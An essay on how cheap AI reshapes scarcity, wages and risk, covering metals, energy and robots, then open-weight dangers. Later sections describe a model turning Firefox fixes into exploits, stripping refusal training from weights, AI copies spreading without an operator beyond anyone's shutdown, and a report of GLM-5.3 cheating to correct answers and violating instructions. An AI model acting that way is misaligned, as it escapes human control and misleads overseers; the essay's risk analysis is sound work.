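At $10 an hour, $1,000 buys 100 hours of AI labour, enough to make 50 motors. There is enough copper for 55, so AI labour is the limit and the factories make 50. If the price of AI labour falls to $1 an hour, the same money buys enough labour for 500 motors, but the supply of copper limits output to 55, a rise of only 10%.

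Income also shifts to the owners of the scarce input. Each motor now needs only $2 of AI labour. If motors sell for $100 and copper is the only other cost, factories competing for copper will bid up its price until the copper in one motor costs about $98. Nearly all the revenue then goes to the copper's owners. Electricity suppliers would gain in the same way if electricity ran short instead.

Real factories have more options. If AI finds a motor design that needs only 4 kg of copper, output rises to 68 motors. Engineers can sometimes use aluminium instead, and a high copper price makes it worth opening new mines. Thinking can therefore get more output from limited physical inputs, so the premise holds only where these options run out or take a long time.

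### From land to labour to machines

The scarce factor has changed before. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes three eras with three simple formulas, in which F stands for whatever process combines the inputs:

- before industrialisation: output = technology × F(land, labour)
- industrial age: output = technology × F(capital, labour)
- after AGI: output = technology × F(capital, labour + machines)

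Before industrialisation, people could have more children but couldn't make much more farmland. Each extra worker on the same land added less food than the one before, and the population grew until an extra worker added barely enough to live on. Because land was scarce, it was worth far more relative to other inputs than it is today.

Industrialisation reversed this. People could build machines much faster than the population grew, so workers became the scarce factor. Output in advanced countries has since grown about 20-fold, and the value of an hour's work has risen with it.

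The third formula adds machines to labour, on the assumption that they can do anything a worker can. People are therefore no scarcer than machines. Every input in this formula can be built or reproduced, so neither land nor labour holds back growth.

But Korinek expects scarcity to continue, because some inputs will be much harder to expand than others. These should become relatively more expensive. Computers, robots and human labour might become cheaper compared with housing, energy and food. That would hurt people who live on wages, because their pay would buy less of these necessities.

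Four physical inputs could become the scarce factor.

| Input | Can people or machines make more? | What slows this down |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactured capital (chips, factories, robots) | Yes | Building time, skills, and the other three inputs |
| Energy | Yes, up to very distant physical limits | Power plants, fuel supply, grids |
| Raw materials | No, but they can find, recycle or replace them | Mines and refineries |
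| Land | Hardly at all, though they can build upwards | Location, planning rules |

Only the last two are scarce by nature. A chip shortage can be severe, but it is temporary if companies can build more factories.

Korinek points out that the law also creates scarcity. A patent can keep a drug expensive even when it is cheap to make. Publishing a model's weights removes this kind of scarcity for the model itself, but not for a patented drug or machine that someone wants to make with its help.

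### Wages below subsistence

Epoch AI argues that AGI could eventually push wages below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to stay alive. The argument uses a standard formula for output:

output = technology × labour^a × capital^b × land^c

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. In a competitive market, the hourly wage equals the value of the extra output from one more hour of labour. If AGI can do all human work, every running copy counts as extra labour. The table shows the effect of this extra labour, using illustrative exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land.

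| Change | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Labour grows tenfold | 4.0 times | Falls 60% |
| Labour and capital grow tenfold | 7.9 times | Falls 21% |
| Labour, capital and land grow tenfold | 10 times | No change |
| Labour and capital grow tenfold, technology doubles | 15.9 times | Rises 59% |

Epoch AI thinks labour could grow much faster than capital in the short run. The world's stock of computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the US railway network would be an enormous project. If labour did outgrow capital, wages would fall because there would be too many workers, human and artificial, for the available factories and infrastructure.

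In the long run, machines can build more factories but can't make more land. Before industrialisation, wages had a floor because when pay fell below subsistence, people died and labour became scarcer. AGI removes this floor because it can keep working as long as its output covers the cost of running it, mainly energy, and that could be less than the cost of feeding a person.

People would also have to outbid computing companies for land. A hectare of average wheat land yields about 3.5 tonnes of grain a year, worth roughly $800. A solar farm on the same hectare could generate around 700 MWh a year. If computing companies paid just one cent per kWh above the cost of generating the electricity, the solar farm would earn about $7,000 a year after costs. If demand for computing were unlimited, wheat would have to become much more expensive before it was worth growing there.

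Epoch AI guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100. The forecast covers only wages, and people could still live well on dividends, state benefits or charity.

The main objection is that technology has raised wages for two centuries and AI could speed up technological progress. Epoch AI accepts that this could keep wages high for many years after AGI arrives. With the exponents in the table, if labour and capital both grew by 30% a year, technology would have to improve by about 2.7% a year to keep wages steady. That is faster than rich countries have usually managed, but it seems possible if AI does much of the research.

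Technology can't improve forever, though. As Epoch AI points out, growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the fixed supply of land and energy pulls wages down again. This supports the conclusion that wages can't rise indefinitely while machines keep multiplying, but it gives no reason to expect wages to start falling this century.

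The formula also assumes that landowners always receive 10% of income, however scarce land becomes. If other inputs are poor substitutes for land, their share will grow, as the copper owners' share did, and wages will fall faster.

Korinek and Suh added a mineral in fixed supply, which accounts for 10% of income, to their scenario of steady automation, in which wages otherwise rise forever. Wages then peaked after about 10 years, and after 25 years workers earned no more than the capital that could replace them. As machines multiply, each has less of the mineral, so new investment returns less and eventually stops. Automation continues, and labour stops being scarce even though some tasks still need people.

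In a separate version without the mineral, Korinek and Suh let AI automate research as well, and wages rose faster and faster. They think both effects are likely, with fixed resources eventually holding back growth, but they don't combine them in one model, so it's unclear how long wages would rise before they fell.

### What limits AI now

The AI industry is the best current test of the premise, since it has plenty of money but is short of several physical inputs. In its November 2026 World Energy Outlook, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that data centres will use about 1,000 TWh of electricity a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). They used 485 TWh in 2025. An earlier IEA report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projected a slightly lower 950 TWh, which would be only about 3% of the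 world's electricity demand.

The difficulty is getting enough power to particular places quickly. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the outlook lists 93 large AI sites with a combined planned capacity of around 50 GW, which is roughly Britain's peak demand according to *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (Eastmoney, 2026). In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would need more power than current peak demand, although companies probably won't build them all.

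According to the IEA outlook reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the main limits on growth are slow grid connections and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one component. People can build or approve all of these, so the scarce factor is currently manufactured capital rather than energy or materials as such.

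How much can connect to the grid depends partly on connection rules. Projects totalling more than 2,500 GW, including solar and wind farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting to connect worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The IEA estimates that better use of existing grids and more flexible connection rules could make room for up to 1,600 GW of these projects in the near term.

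Some American developers are avoiding the queue by building gas power stations next to their data centres. But this has worsened the shortage of gas turbines. Orders rose by 70% in 2025, and manufacturers can't keep up. According to the IEA, a data centre that generates its own power also needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand to keep its supply reliable.

Running AI on home computers avoids the queue for grid connections because houses are already connected. Ten million gaming PCs at 500 watts each would draw 5 GW, a tenth of the planned capacity of the 93 sites. But they would do much less computing with that power than data-centre chips would.

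AI can also make energy supplies go further, as the copper-saving design did for copper. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, although video generation and agentic work can use hundreds or thousands of times as much as a simple text query. It also estimates that known uses of AI in industry and elsewhere could save more than 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) of energy a year by 2035, if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. That is more than three times what data centres may use in 2030, though much of the energy saved would be fuel rather than electricity.

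Land is even less of a constraint. Solar farms producing 700 MWh per hectare could supply the entire 1,000 TWh from less than 0.1% of the world's cropland.

### Ore in the ground and metal in a factory

People often mistake a shortage of mines or refineries for a shortage of the minerals themselves. Two groups of metals that matter for robots and data centres show the difference.

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Some of them, mainly neodymium and praseodymium, go into the strong magnets in electric motors, including those that move a robot's joints. The US Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2025* put world mine production at about 390,000 tonnes in 2024 and reserves at more than 90 million tonnes. Reserves, the deposits that companies could mine profitably at current prices, would last about 230 years at the 2024 rate.

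Refining is much more concentrated. The IEA estimates that in 2024 China mined about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets and refined about 90%. In April 2025 China began requiring licences for exports of several rare earths and magnets made with them. Within two months, several carmakers had paused production for lack of parts, and Elon Musk said the controls had affected Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus.

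A large fleet of robots would run into the same limit. Suppose 100 million humanoid robots each contained 3 kg of magnets that were 30% rare earths. They would need 90,000 tonnes of rare-earth metal, which is less than 1% of the suitable reserves even if only a fifth of the 90 million tonnes is the right kind. But the magnets would weigh 300,000 tonnes, roughly what the world makes in a year, and cars and wind turbines need magnets too.

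Gallium is used in power electronics, which convert electricity to the voltage a chip or motor needs. The Geological Survey estimates that producers extracted about 760 tonnes of new gallium in 2024, 99% of it in China, while the world's bauxite contains more than a million tonnes, much of it too costly to recover. Most gallium is a by-product of turning bauxite into aluminium, so a higher gallium price alone doesn't lead companies to mine more bauxite. They can produce more gallium without new deposits, but they have to add recovery equipment to existing refineries, which takes time and money.

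For both metals, the binding limit is processing capacity and, at times, government policy. This is weak evidence that raw materials will soon hold back output, and better evidence that factories will.

### Why robots decide the question

A model on a laptop cannot dig ore, build a refinery or string power lines. Suppose purely mental work makes up a fifth of all costs in an economy. If AI did that work for free and all other costs stayed the same, goods would be 20% cheaper on average, which is a large gain but leaves most of the cost in place.

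Korinek's third era therefore depends on robots as well as software. He assumes that robots able to do any physical job will arrive soon after AGI, though he notes they will probably take longer than five years.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as a system of AI models, robots, mines, power plants and factories that could maintain itself and grow without any human work. She thinks it will more likely than not exist within 10 years. Lee puts the chance of it existing within 20 years at under 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

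Cotra and Lee disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mainly their software, which is improving quickly, while Lee points to their bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right amount of force, and a human body can keep working for decades. A robot that needed a factory repair every week would be useless for most jobs, no matter how good its software was.

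Lee also expects the last part of each job to be the hardest to automate. For most tasks, a cheap specialised machine can do 95 to 99% of the work if a person brings it parts and fixes it when it breaks. Someone may have to be at a particular mine in Chile to do the 1% the machines can't. He thinks this remaining work would still take a very large number of people across a whole economy. Cotra guesses that AI now depends on the work of tens of millions of people.

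Much of what these people know is also unwritten. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Cotra replies that companies will have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks very advanced AI might invent small self-copying machines based on biology and not need humanoid robots.

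Companies still make few humanoid robots. Cotra puts output in the thousands or tens of thousands, and the research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 in 2025. Ordinary industrial robots are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new installations in 2024, but most of these robots stay in one place and repeat a narrow set of movements.

If the output of humanoid robots doubled every year from 13,000 in 2025, manufacturers would have made about 106 million by the end of 2037. All of them would still be working if they never wore out, but only about 1 million would be if each lasted a week. Lee's concern about repairs therefore matters as much as the growth rate. Nobody yet knows whether output can double for 12 years in a row.

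Until such robots exist, cheap AI makes human physical work more valuable. Cotra and Lee both think that, long before AI is fully self-sufficient, it could use cameras and earpieces to guide unskilled people through each step of a job. A good local model might help its owner repair a pump in a similar way. People would still do the physical work, which would then be the scarce factor. More people could do skilled manual jobs, which might lower the pay of today's specialists, but there would be plenty of demand for people who can lift, carry and repair things.

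### What if people stay scarce?

Human work could remain scarce even after robots can do all of it, if customers want a person to do it. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed this with the economists Alex Imas (Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago) and Phil Trammell (Epoch AI and Stanford).

Imas expects people to keep paying for what he calls relational goods and services, whose value depends partly on human involvement. He includes some of the work of doctors as well as that of ballet dancers and baristas. AI might do nearly all of a doctor's work, including diagnosis, but patients might pay more to hear the result from a person.

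Imas tested the idea with art prints that people paid real money for. When there was only one copy, they valued a print by a human artist much more highly than one by AI. When they learned that there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot, but the price of the AI print didn't change. Imas concludes that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. The result also suggests that this premium is limited, because much of it disappeared once the print was no longer unique, and most services are more routine than a one-off artwork.

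Whether a preference for human services could support the pay of most workers depends on how people spend the money automation saves them. Suppose a household spends $50 a week on machine-made goods and $50 on human services, and machine-made goods become ten times cheaper. If the household buys only twice as many goods, it spends $10 on them and has $90 left for services. If it buys 15 times as many, it spends $75 and has $25 left.

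History offers some support for the optimistic case. Imas points out that in the early 19th century the economist David Ricardo feared machines would leave workers without jobs. Machines did take over most of the jobs of Ricardo's time, but people spent the resulting savings on services, and wages still make up about 60% of income.

Trammell thinks this precedent may not hold. No product has yet been fully automated across its whole supply chain. Even for American computers and electronics, about half the value still goes to workers somewhere along the chain. Once machines make a product from start to finish, none of the money spent on it will reach workers.

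Trammell also expects machines to keep producing new things to buy. Over the centuries, people have invented a huge range of products, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. A Mongolian economist centuries ago might instead have predicted that, once people had all the horses, yurts and yogurt they wanted, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Trammell's central forecast is that the same pattern will continue with AI, though he says it could go either way.

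Computing has behaved in both ways. According to Patel, the number of transistors in the world has risen at least a trillion-fold, yet computing's share of the economy has fallen because the value of each extra unit fell so quickly. But he also says an H100 now costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though the world has far more computing power. Better AI has created new uses for chips, and demand has grown faster than manufacturers can increase supply.

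The owners of machines may also prefer more machines to human services. Patel gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who could take more of Meta's profits as dividends and spend them but has the company build data centres instead. If a few owners keep reinvesting almost everything, they will end up with most of the wealth, and little of their spending will go to workers once robots can build the data centres. Imas replies that rich people have usually spent their fortunes or given them away eventually, and that owners have less reason to keep saving as returns on investment fall. He concedes that this might not apply to someone who never dies or who wants wealth for its own sake.

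## Dangerous uses and systems that nobody can switch off

Cheap AI could endanger humanity even if wages held up and copper stayed plentiful. In the simplest case, a few people use a model they run themselves to cause mass harm. Five claims have to be true for this to end in catastrophe:

1. Some capability lets a small group cause mass harm.
2. Models with that capability run on private machines.
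3. Someone wants to use it that way.
4. Nobody can monitor the use or withdraw the model.
5. Defences don't keep up.

Models that fit on a gaming graphics card have so far matched the best models about a year later, so most capabilities will probably reach private machines if developers keep publishing weights. The evidence for the other claims differs greatly between hacking and biology.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

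Building a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments might ban nuclear physics, but someone would eventually leak or rediscover the method, and governments could not confiscate all the world's glass. Even in Bostrom's more optimistic version of this scenario, attackers destroy many cities and the survivors live under constant surveillance.

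Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls (beneficial inventions) and grey ones (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, the hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop people from committing crimes in secret, no authority can solve global problems, and motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

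An attack that does more damage can count as a vulnerability even if it is harder to carry out. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could release a disease that killed billions, that would count as a vulnerability even if only one team ever succeeded.

The chance of a success depends on how many people try and how good they are:

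chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^attempts

Suppose one person in ten million would attempt such an attack. If only 100,000 specialists have the skill, probably none of them would try. If AI gives the skill to a billion people, about 100 would. If each of them has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%, and if each has a 5% chance, it is over 99%.

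Bostrom points out that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. Although Aum had plenty of money and trained scientists, its biological attacks caused no known deaths.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an earlier draft of Bostrom's paper, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on stronger government. History can't settle the matter, because people can look back only on inventions that civilisation survived.

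### Attacks on software

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August 2026, has a well-documented dangerous capability. In Z.ai's own tests, it was about as good at finding known software flaws as the leading US models of that summer, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Mozilla publishes the code of Firefox's security fixes before the fixes reach users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 could turn these unshipped fixes into working exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw. It succeeded against all six Firefox releases from 17 September to 26 October, for about $1,000 each. The research on Firefox cost over $100,000 in total, so the low price applies only after a lot of preparation. Spending about the same amount on Google's Chrome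 browser produced no working attack.

The result is strong evidence that open-weight models can do work that until recently required scarce experts. But an attack on a browser would do far less harm than a catastrophe. It could let criminals steal many people's passwords, whereas a catastrophe would require something like shutting down power and water across whole countries for longer than people could cope.

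GLM-5.3 is also too big for most homes. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* notes that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which runs at around one token per second on a well-equipped home workstation. If GLM-5.3 costs $4 per million output tokens to rent, as Kimi K2.6 does, and output makes up only a tenth of a $1,000 bill, the bill covers 25 million output tokens. The workstation would need more than nine months to generate that many. Firefox now ships updates every week, so the fix would reach users long before the exploit was ready.

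This protection may not last. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-flash, runs at around 20 tokens per second on a graphics card that costs about $6,000, according to jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*. The Firefox result came from the full model, so it's unclear how much of that ability the smaller version has.

### Biological weapons

A disease that spreads by itself could do far more damage than a stolen password, but someone has to make it in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps with the laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn tasks that model making a virus, using harmless materials. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025 with the developers' safety filters turned off.

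In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. These were just four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect in either direction. The AI group got further at almost every intermediate step, and 69% of them learned to grow cells, compared with 55% of the others. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

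If AI raised each attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.14%, the chance that at least one of 100 attackers succeeded would rise from about 10% to 13%. A modest benefit to each person could therefore matter if enough people tried. But multiplying the chance of success by the same factor would not help someone who fails at the basic tasks, because their chance starts at zero.

The trial is still relevant to home computers because a gaming card in late 2026 can probably run models about as capable as the best ones of mid-2025, although small models store fewer facts and may be weaker in biology. Current frontier models are much better, and the trial can't show what they would do.

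*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found more worrying results for biology tasks done on a computer, where AI helped novices substantially. The difference between the two studies fits the view that laboratory skill is now a bigger obstacle than information. A model can't supply steady hands, equipment, materials or a place to work unnoticed, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. AI that watches through a camera and corrects its user's mistakes could make lack of skill less of an obstacle in the laboratory, as it could in skilled manual jobs.

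Recent assessments of open-weight models do not include laboratory work. The American company Reflection tested its open-weight model Beam by having novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial was small and had one significant outlier, so it is weak evidence that the models are safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls the field's methods immature and often opaque.

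### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can remove this training. Only one skilled person has to do it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that this person can then share the altered model with everyone else. Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, produced the framework together.

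Leaving hazardous material out of the training data is a longer-lasting safeguard. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first and largest stage of training, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). An attacker can't unlock knowledge that a model never learned and has to teach it instead. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist such teaching far better than models that developers try to fix afterwards, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

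Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a model to be bad at a subject while it was learning everything else. They used ordinary medical knowledge as a test case. Restoring that knowledge took over 20 times as much medical text as it did for a model trained on filtered data alone. Their model had only 1 billion parameters, so the method may work differently in a model the size of Muse Glimmer.

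AI models trained on genes and proteins instead of text raise the same problem. The developers of two well-known models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viruses out of the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody had tested how easily users could put this knowledge back.

Filtering doesn't stop someone from giving a model the missing documents and asking for help with them. It works best against novices who couldn't find or recognise the right documents, who are also the people AI would otherwise help most. Filtering also makes the model less useful to vaccine developers.

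### Marginal risk

A dangerous answer matters less if the same answer is in a library. Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds to what people can already do:

marginal risk = expected harm if the model is released − expected harm if it isn't

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging open models by comparing them with alternatives such as books, search engines, closed models and open models that people have already downloaded.

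This baseline rises as other models improve. In spring 2026, hardly anyone outside a few companies could use a model that wrote browser exploits. Anthropic reports that its restricted model Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. The release of GLM-5.3 then made a similar ability available to anyone with enough hardware or money, which probably added a good deal of risk. Once people can download a stronger open model, withdrawing GLM-5.3 would achieve little even if it were possible.

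Developers of open-weight models have moved from comparing them with closed models to comparing them with other open ones. In August 2025, OpenAI retrained its open-weight gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI was already selling. In November 2026, Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, which anyone can download. If every developer only has to match the last open model, each release can look harmless while the total danger grows. Tse and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation. For example, if the yearly chance of a major attack starts at 1% and each of 20 releases adds 0.1 percentage points, the chance rises to 3%.

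For someone planning harm, a closed model isn't an equal substitute for an open one if its developer monitors how it is used. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them, according to Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report*. A private copy of an open model would have left no record for anyone to find. But hosting companies don't always notice misuse. No provider's safeguards stopped Ament and colleagues when they rented GLM-5.3, so hosting gave the public little protection in that case.

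### The defenders' case

AI models that can find security flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who can fix them. Mozilla fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox 148 after scanning the browser with Claude Opus 4.6, and 271 in Firefox 150 after using Mythos Preview, according to Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both better models and better methods of directing them.

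Those were closed models, but open ones can do similar work. According to Z.ai figures relayed by SemiAnalysis, GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. A hospital or power company can also use an open model to examine its own systems privately.

Defenders have one lasting advantage, because a single fix protects everyone who installs it. If a program has a limited number of flaws and its developers find them first, attackers eventually have none left to exploit. But fixes take time to reach users. In the Firefox study, the attacker learned where to look from the fix, and many organisations install updates months late or never. The shopkeeper could ask Muse Glimmer to check her website, but if it misses a flaw she has no easy way to know. Better models therefore probably help large, well-run software projects more than small businesses with old systems. Ament and colleagues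 make no claim about whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

Defences against disease take longer to deploy than software updates. Even a fast vaccine programme takes months to develop, test and distribute a vaccine, so the claim that defences won't keep up is more plausible for a new disease than for software.

Openness also helps researchers understand the models. Tse and colleagues point out that some safety research, such as tracing how a model arrives at an answer, needs direct access to the weights, and that outsiders can use them to check a developer's claims. This benefit grows slowly and is hard to measure, but it extends to every later model that the research makes safer.

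The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) notes that AI developers and government institutes now consider a major AI-assisted attack a credible concern. The evidence from hacking and biology supports that concern, but not yet the claim that an ordinary person with a gaming PC could cause mass deaths.

### AI running without an operator

In the uses described so far, a person gives the orders. An AI system could also keep running after its owner has died, lost interest or lost control of it, or after someone has deliberately started it and left it unsupervised.

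A company that hosts a model can shut it down because every request goes through the company's servers. It can close an account, stop a program or delete the model, and the system that relied on it stops working. Nobody has this control over published weights. Anyone who finds a running copy can still turn off the computer it runs on, but deleting one copy leaves all the others, and nobody has a list of them.

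An AI model is a file that does nothing until software runs it. To keep running without an operator, a system needs internet access, a supply of computers and software that repeatedly calls the model. Whether such systems spread or die out depends on how many new copies each one starts, on average, before someone removes it. If that average is 0.8, a hundred copies shrink to about 11 after ten generations, whereas at 1.2 they grow to about 620.

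Home hardware could run many AI systems but limits how capable they can be. Muse Glimmer's 16.8 GB file takes about 22 minutes to send at 100 megabits per second, and millions of gaming PCs could run it. A 4-bit copy of Kimi K3 would take about 34 hours to send at that speed, and Moonshot AI recommends 64 accelerators to run it. Few places have that much hardware, and its owners would probably notice someone else using it. The owner of a gaming PC might also notice Muse Glimmer running, because it would fill most of the graphics card's memory and slow down games.

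A small model would also have trouble keeping itself running, because even rare mistakes add up over thousands of steps. It could rent a better model for the hard parts, but the company providing that model could then cut off its access.

Such a system would also struggle to cover its costs through honest work. Many copies of the same free model would be competing for ordinary online jobs, so it would earn little more than the cost of its electricity and hardware, leaving almost nothing for expansion. Theft or fraud would pay better but would also give the police a reason to look for it.

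Tests by AISI suggest that models can do many of the separate steps needed to copy themselves and stay running, but can't reliably complete the whole sequence in realistic conditions. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that in outside tests, GLM-5.3 completed some multistage attacks and sometimes violated its instructions.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Z.ai publishes open-weight models and has an interest in that conclusion. The conclusion seems reasonable about whether a model will disobey, since closed models can disobey too. It is less convincing about what happens afterwards, because a developer can stop a closed model that misbehaves unless someone has stolen the weights.

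### Could human-level AI run on a gaming card?

The limit on ability would disappear if human-level AI could run on a home computer. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that it probably could, given a new design that works more like the brain.

Byrnes uses the brain as an upper limit. It has about 10^14 synapses (connections between neurons), each passing on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of at most 10^14 signals per second. If a chip needs about one calculation per signal, it needs at most 10^14 calculations per second to match the brain. An RTX 4090 can do 8.3 × 10^13. Byrnes also estimates that everything a brain has learned comes to less than about 100 billion bits (12.5 GB), which fits in the card's 24 GB of memory.

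Critics in the essay's comments object that memory bandwidth would be the limit, as it is for today's home models. If each calculation needs a new byte from memory, the system has to read 10^14 bytes per second. The card can read about 10^12, so the system would need about 100 cards. A computer engineer adds that storing one byte for each connection would fill tens of terabytes, and estimates that a working system needs almost a thousand data-centre chips.

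Byrnes replies that a program doesn't have to copy the brain neuron by neuron. A group of synapses may do a job that a chip could do in one step, so he thinks counting synapses overstates the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000. This is a guess about how the brain works, and neuroscientists can't yet confirm it. The estimates Restrepo cites, 10^16 to 10^18 calculations per second, would require 120 to 12,000 of the same cards.

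Another objection is that the first human-level systems will need the world's biggest computers, and that what happens then matters more than how efficient later versions become. *Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* similarly argues that intelligence needs computing power in predictable amounts and that progress is mostly smooth. The history of AI since 2020 fits this well, but it covers one family of designs, so it is weaker evidence about a different one. A commenter also objects that humans are far more capable than chimpanzees, even though animal brains may be about as efficient as human brains.

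Byrnes's estimate covers running such a system, not inventing or training it. His *Foom & Doom 1* discusses a scenario in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within weeks or months. Most AI safety researchers consider this extremely unlikely. If it happened, the usual delay between frontier models and those that run on home computers would give no warning, and every gaming card in the world could run a system as able as a person.

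### Terrible and existential outcomes

Bostrom counts an event as "civilisational devastation" if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than 1.2 billion people, but the survivors could rebuild, so this would not in itself be an existential catastrophe. He defines a separate version of his hypothesis for existential catastrophes. The table applies this distinction to the dangers above.

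| Danger | Terrible outcome | What would make it existential |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Weeks without power, water or payments in several countries | Damage that people could never repair, which is hard to imagine from hacking alone |
| Engineered disease | Hundreds of millions of deaths | Near-total mortality, including in remote places, or too few survivors to rebuild |
| AI without an operator | Persistent fraud, theft and hijacked computers | Systems that could take control from people and keep it permanently |

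The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and Europe recovered. A disease would have to be far worse to end humanity, because isolated groups would survive and people change their behaviour when they see others dying. Several diseases released at once would be more dangerous, but harder to make.

AI depends on people for now. If Cotra is right that tens of millions of people keep it working, a system that killed everyone would lose its electricity and spare parts soon afterwards. This would deter a system only if it wanted to survive and understood its situation, and it would not deter a person who wanted to destroy humanity. The protection also disappears if robots become able to run the mines, power plants and factories.

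## Loss of human economic power and conflict over resources

People could also lose control of their future without an attacker or a rogue AI system. States and companies treat people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If cheap AI did all the work, that reason would disappear. Institutions might then serve people less and less, until people could no longer reverse the change. A drastic and permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

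### How people could lose influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways in which people influence the economy and the state. They do it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and without trying because both need people to function. About 60% of US output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies have to hire people and sell them things they want.

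Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might not refuse. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would also lose less by neglecting its schools. Culture has depended on people in a similar way, because beliefs that ruined a community tended to die out with it. If AI systems wrote and spread most of what people read and watch, harmful beliefs could survive without healthy human followers.

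Each step towards this outcome can be sensible for whoever takes it. A company that has people check every decision is slower than its competitors. A state that keeps human officers may fear a rival that doesn't, and students have little reason to train for jobs that AI may soon do. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. If the state taxes AI companies and uses the money to support everyone, people can eat, but they depend on the state and lose the leverage they had as taxpayers.

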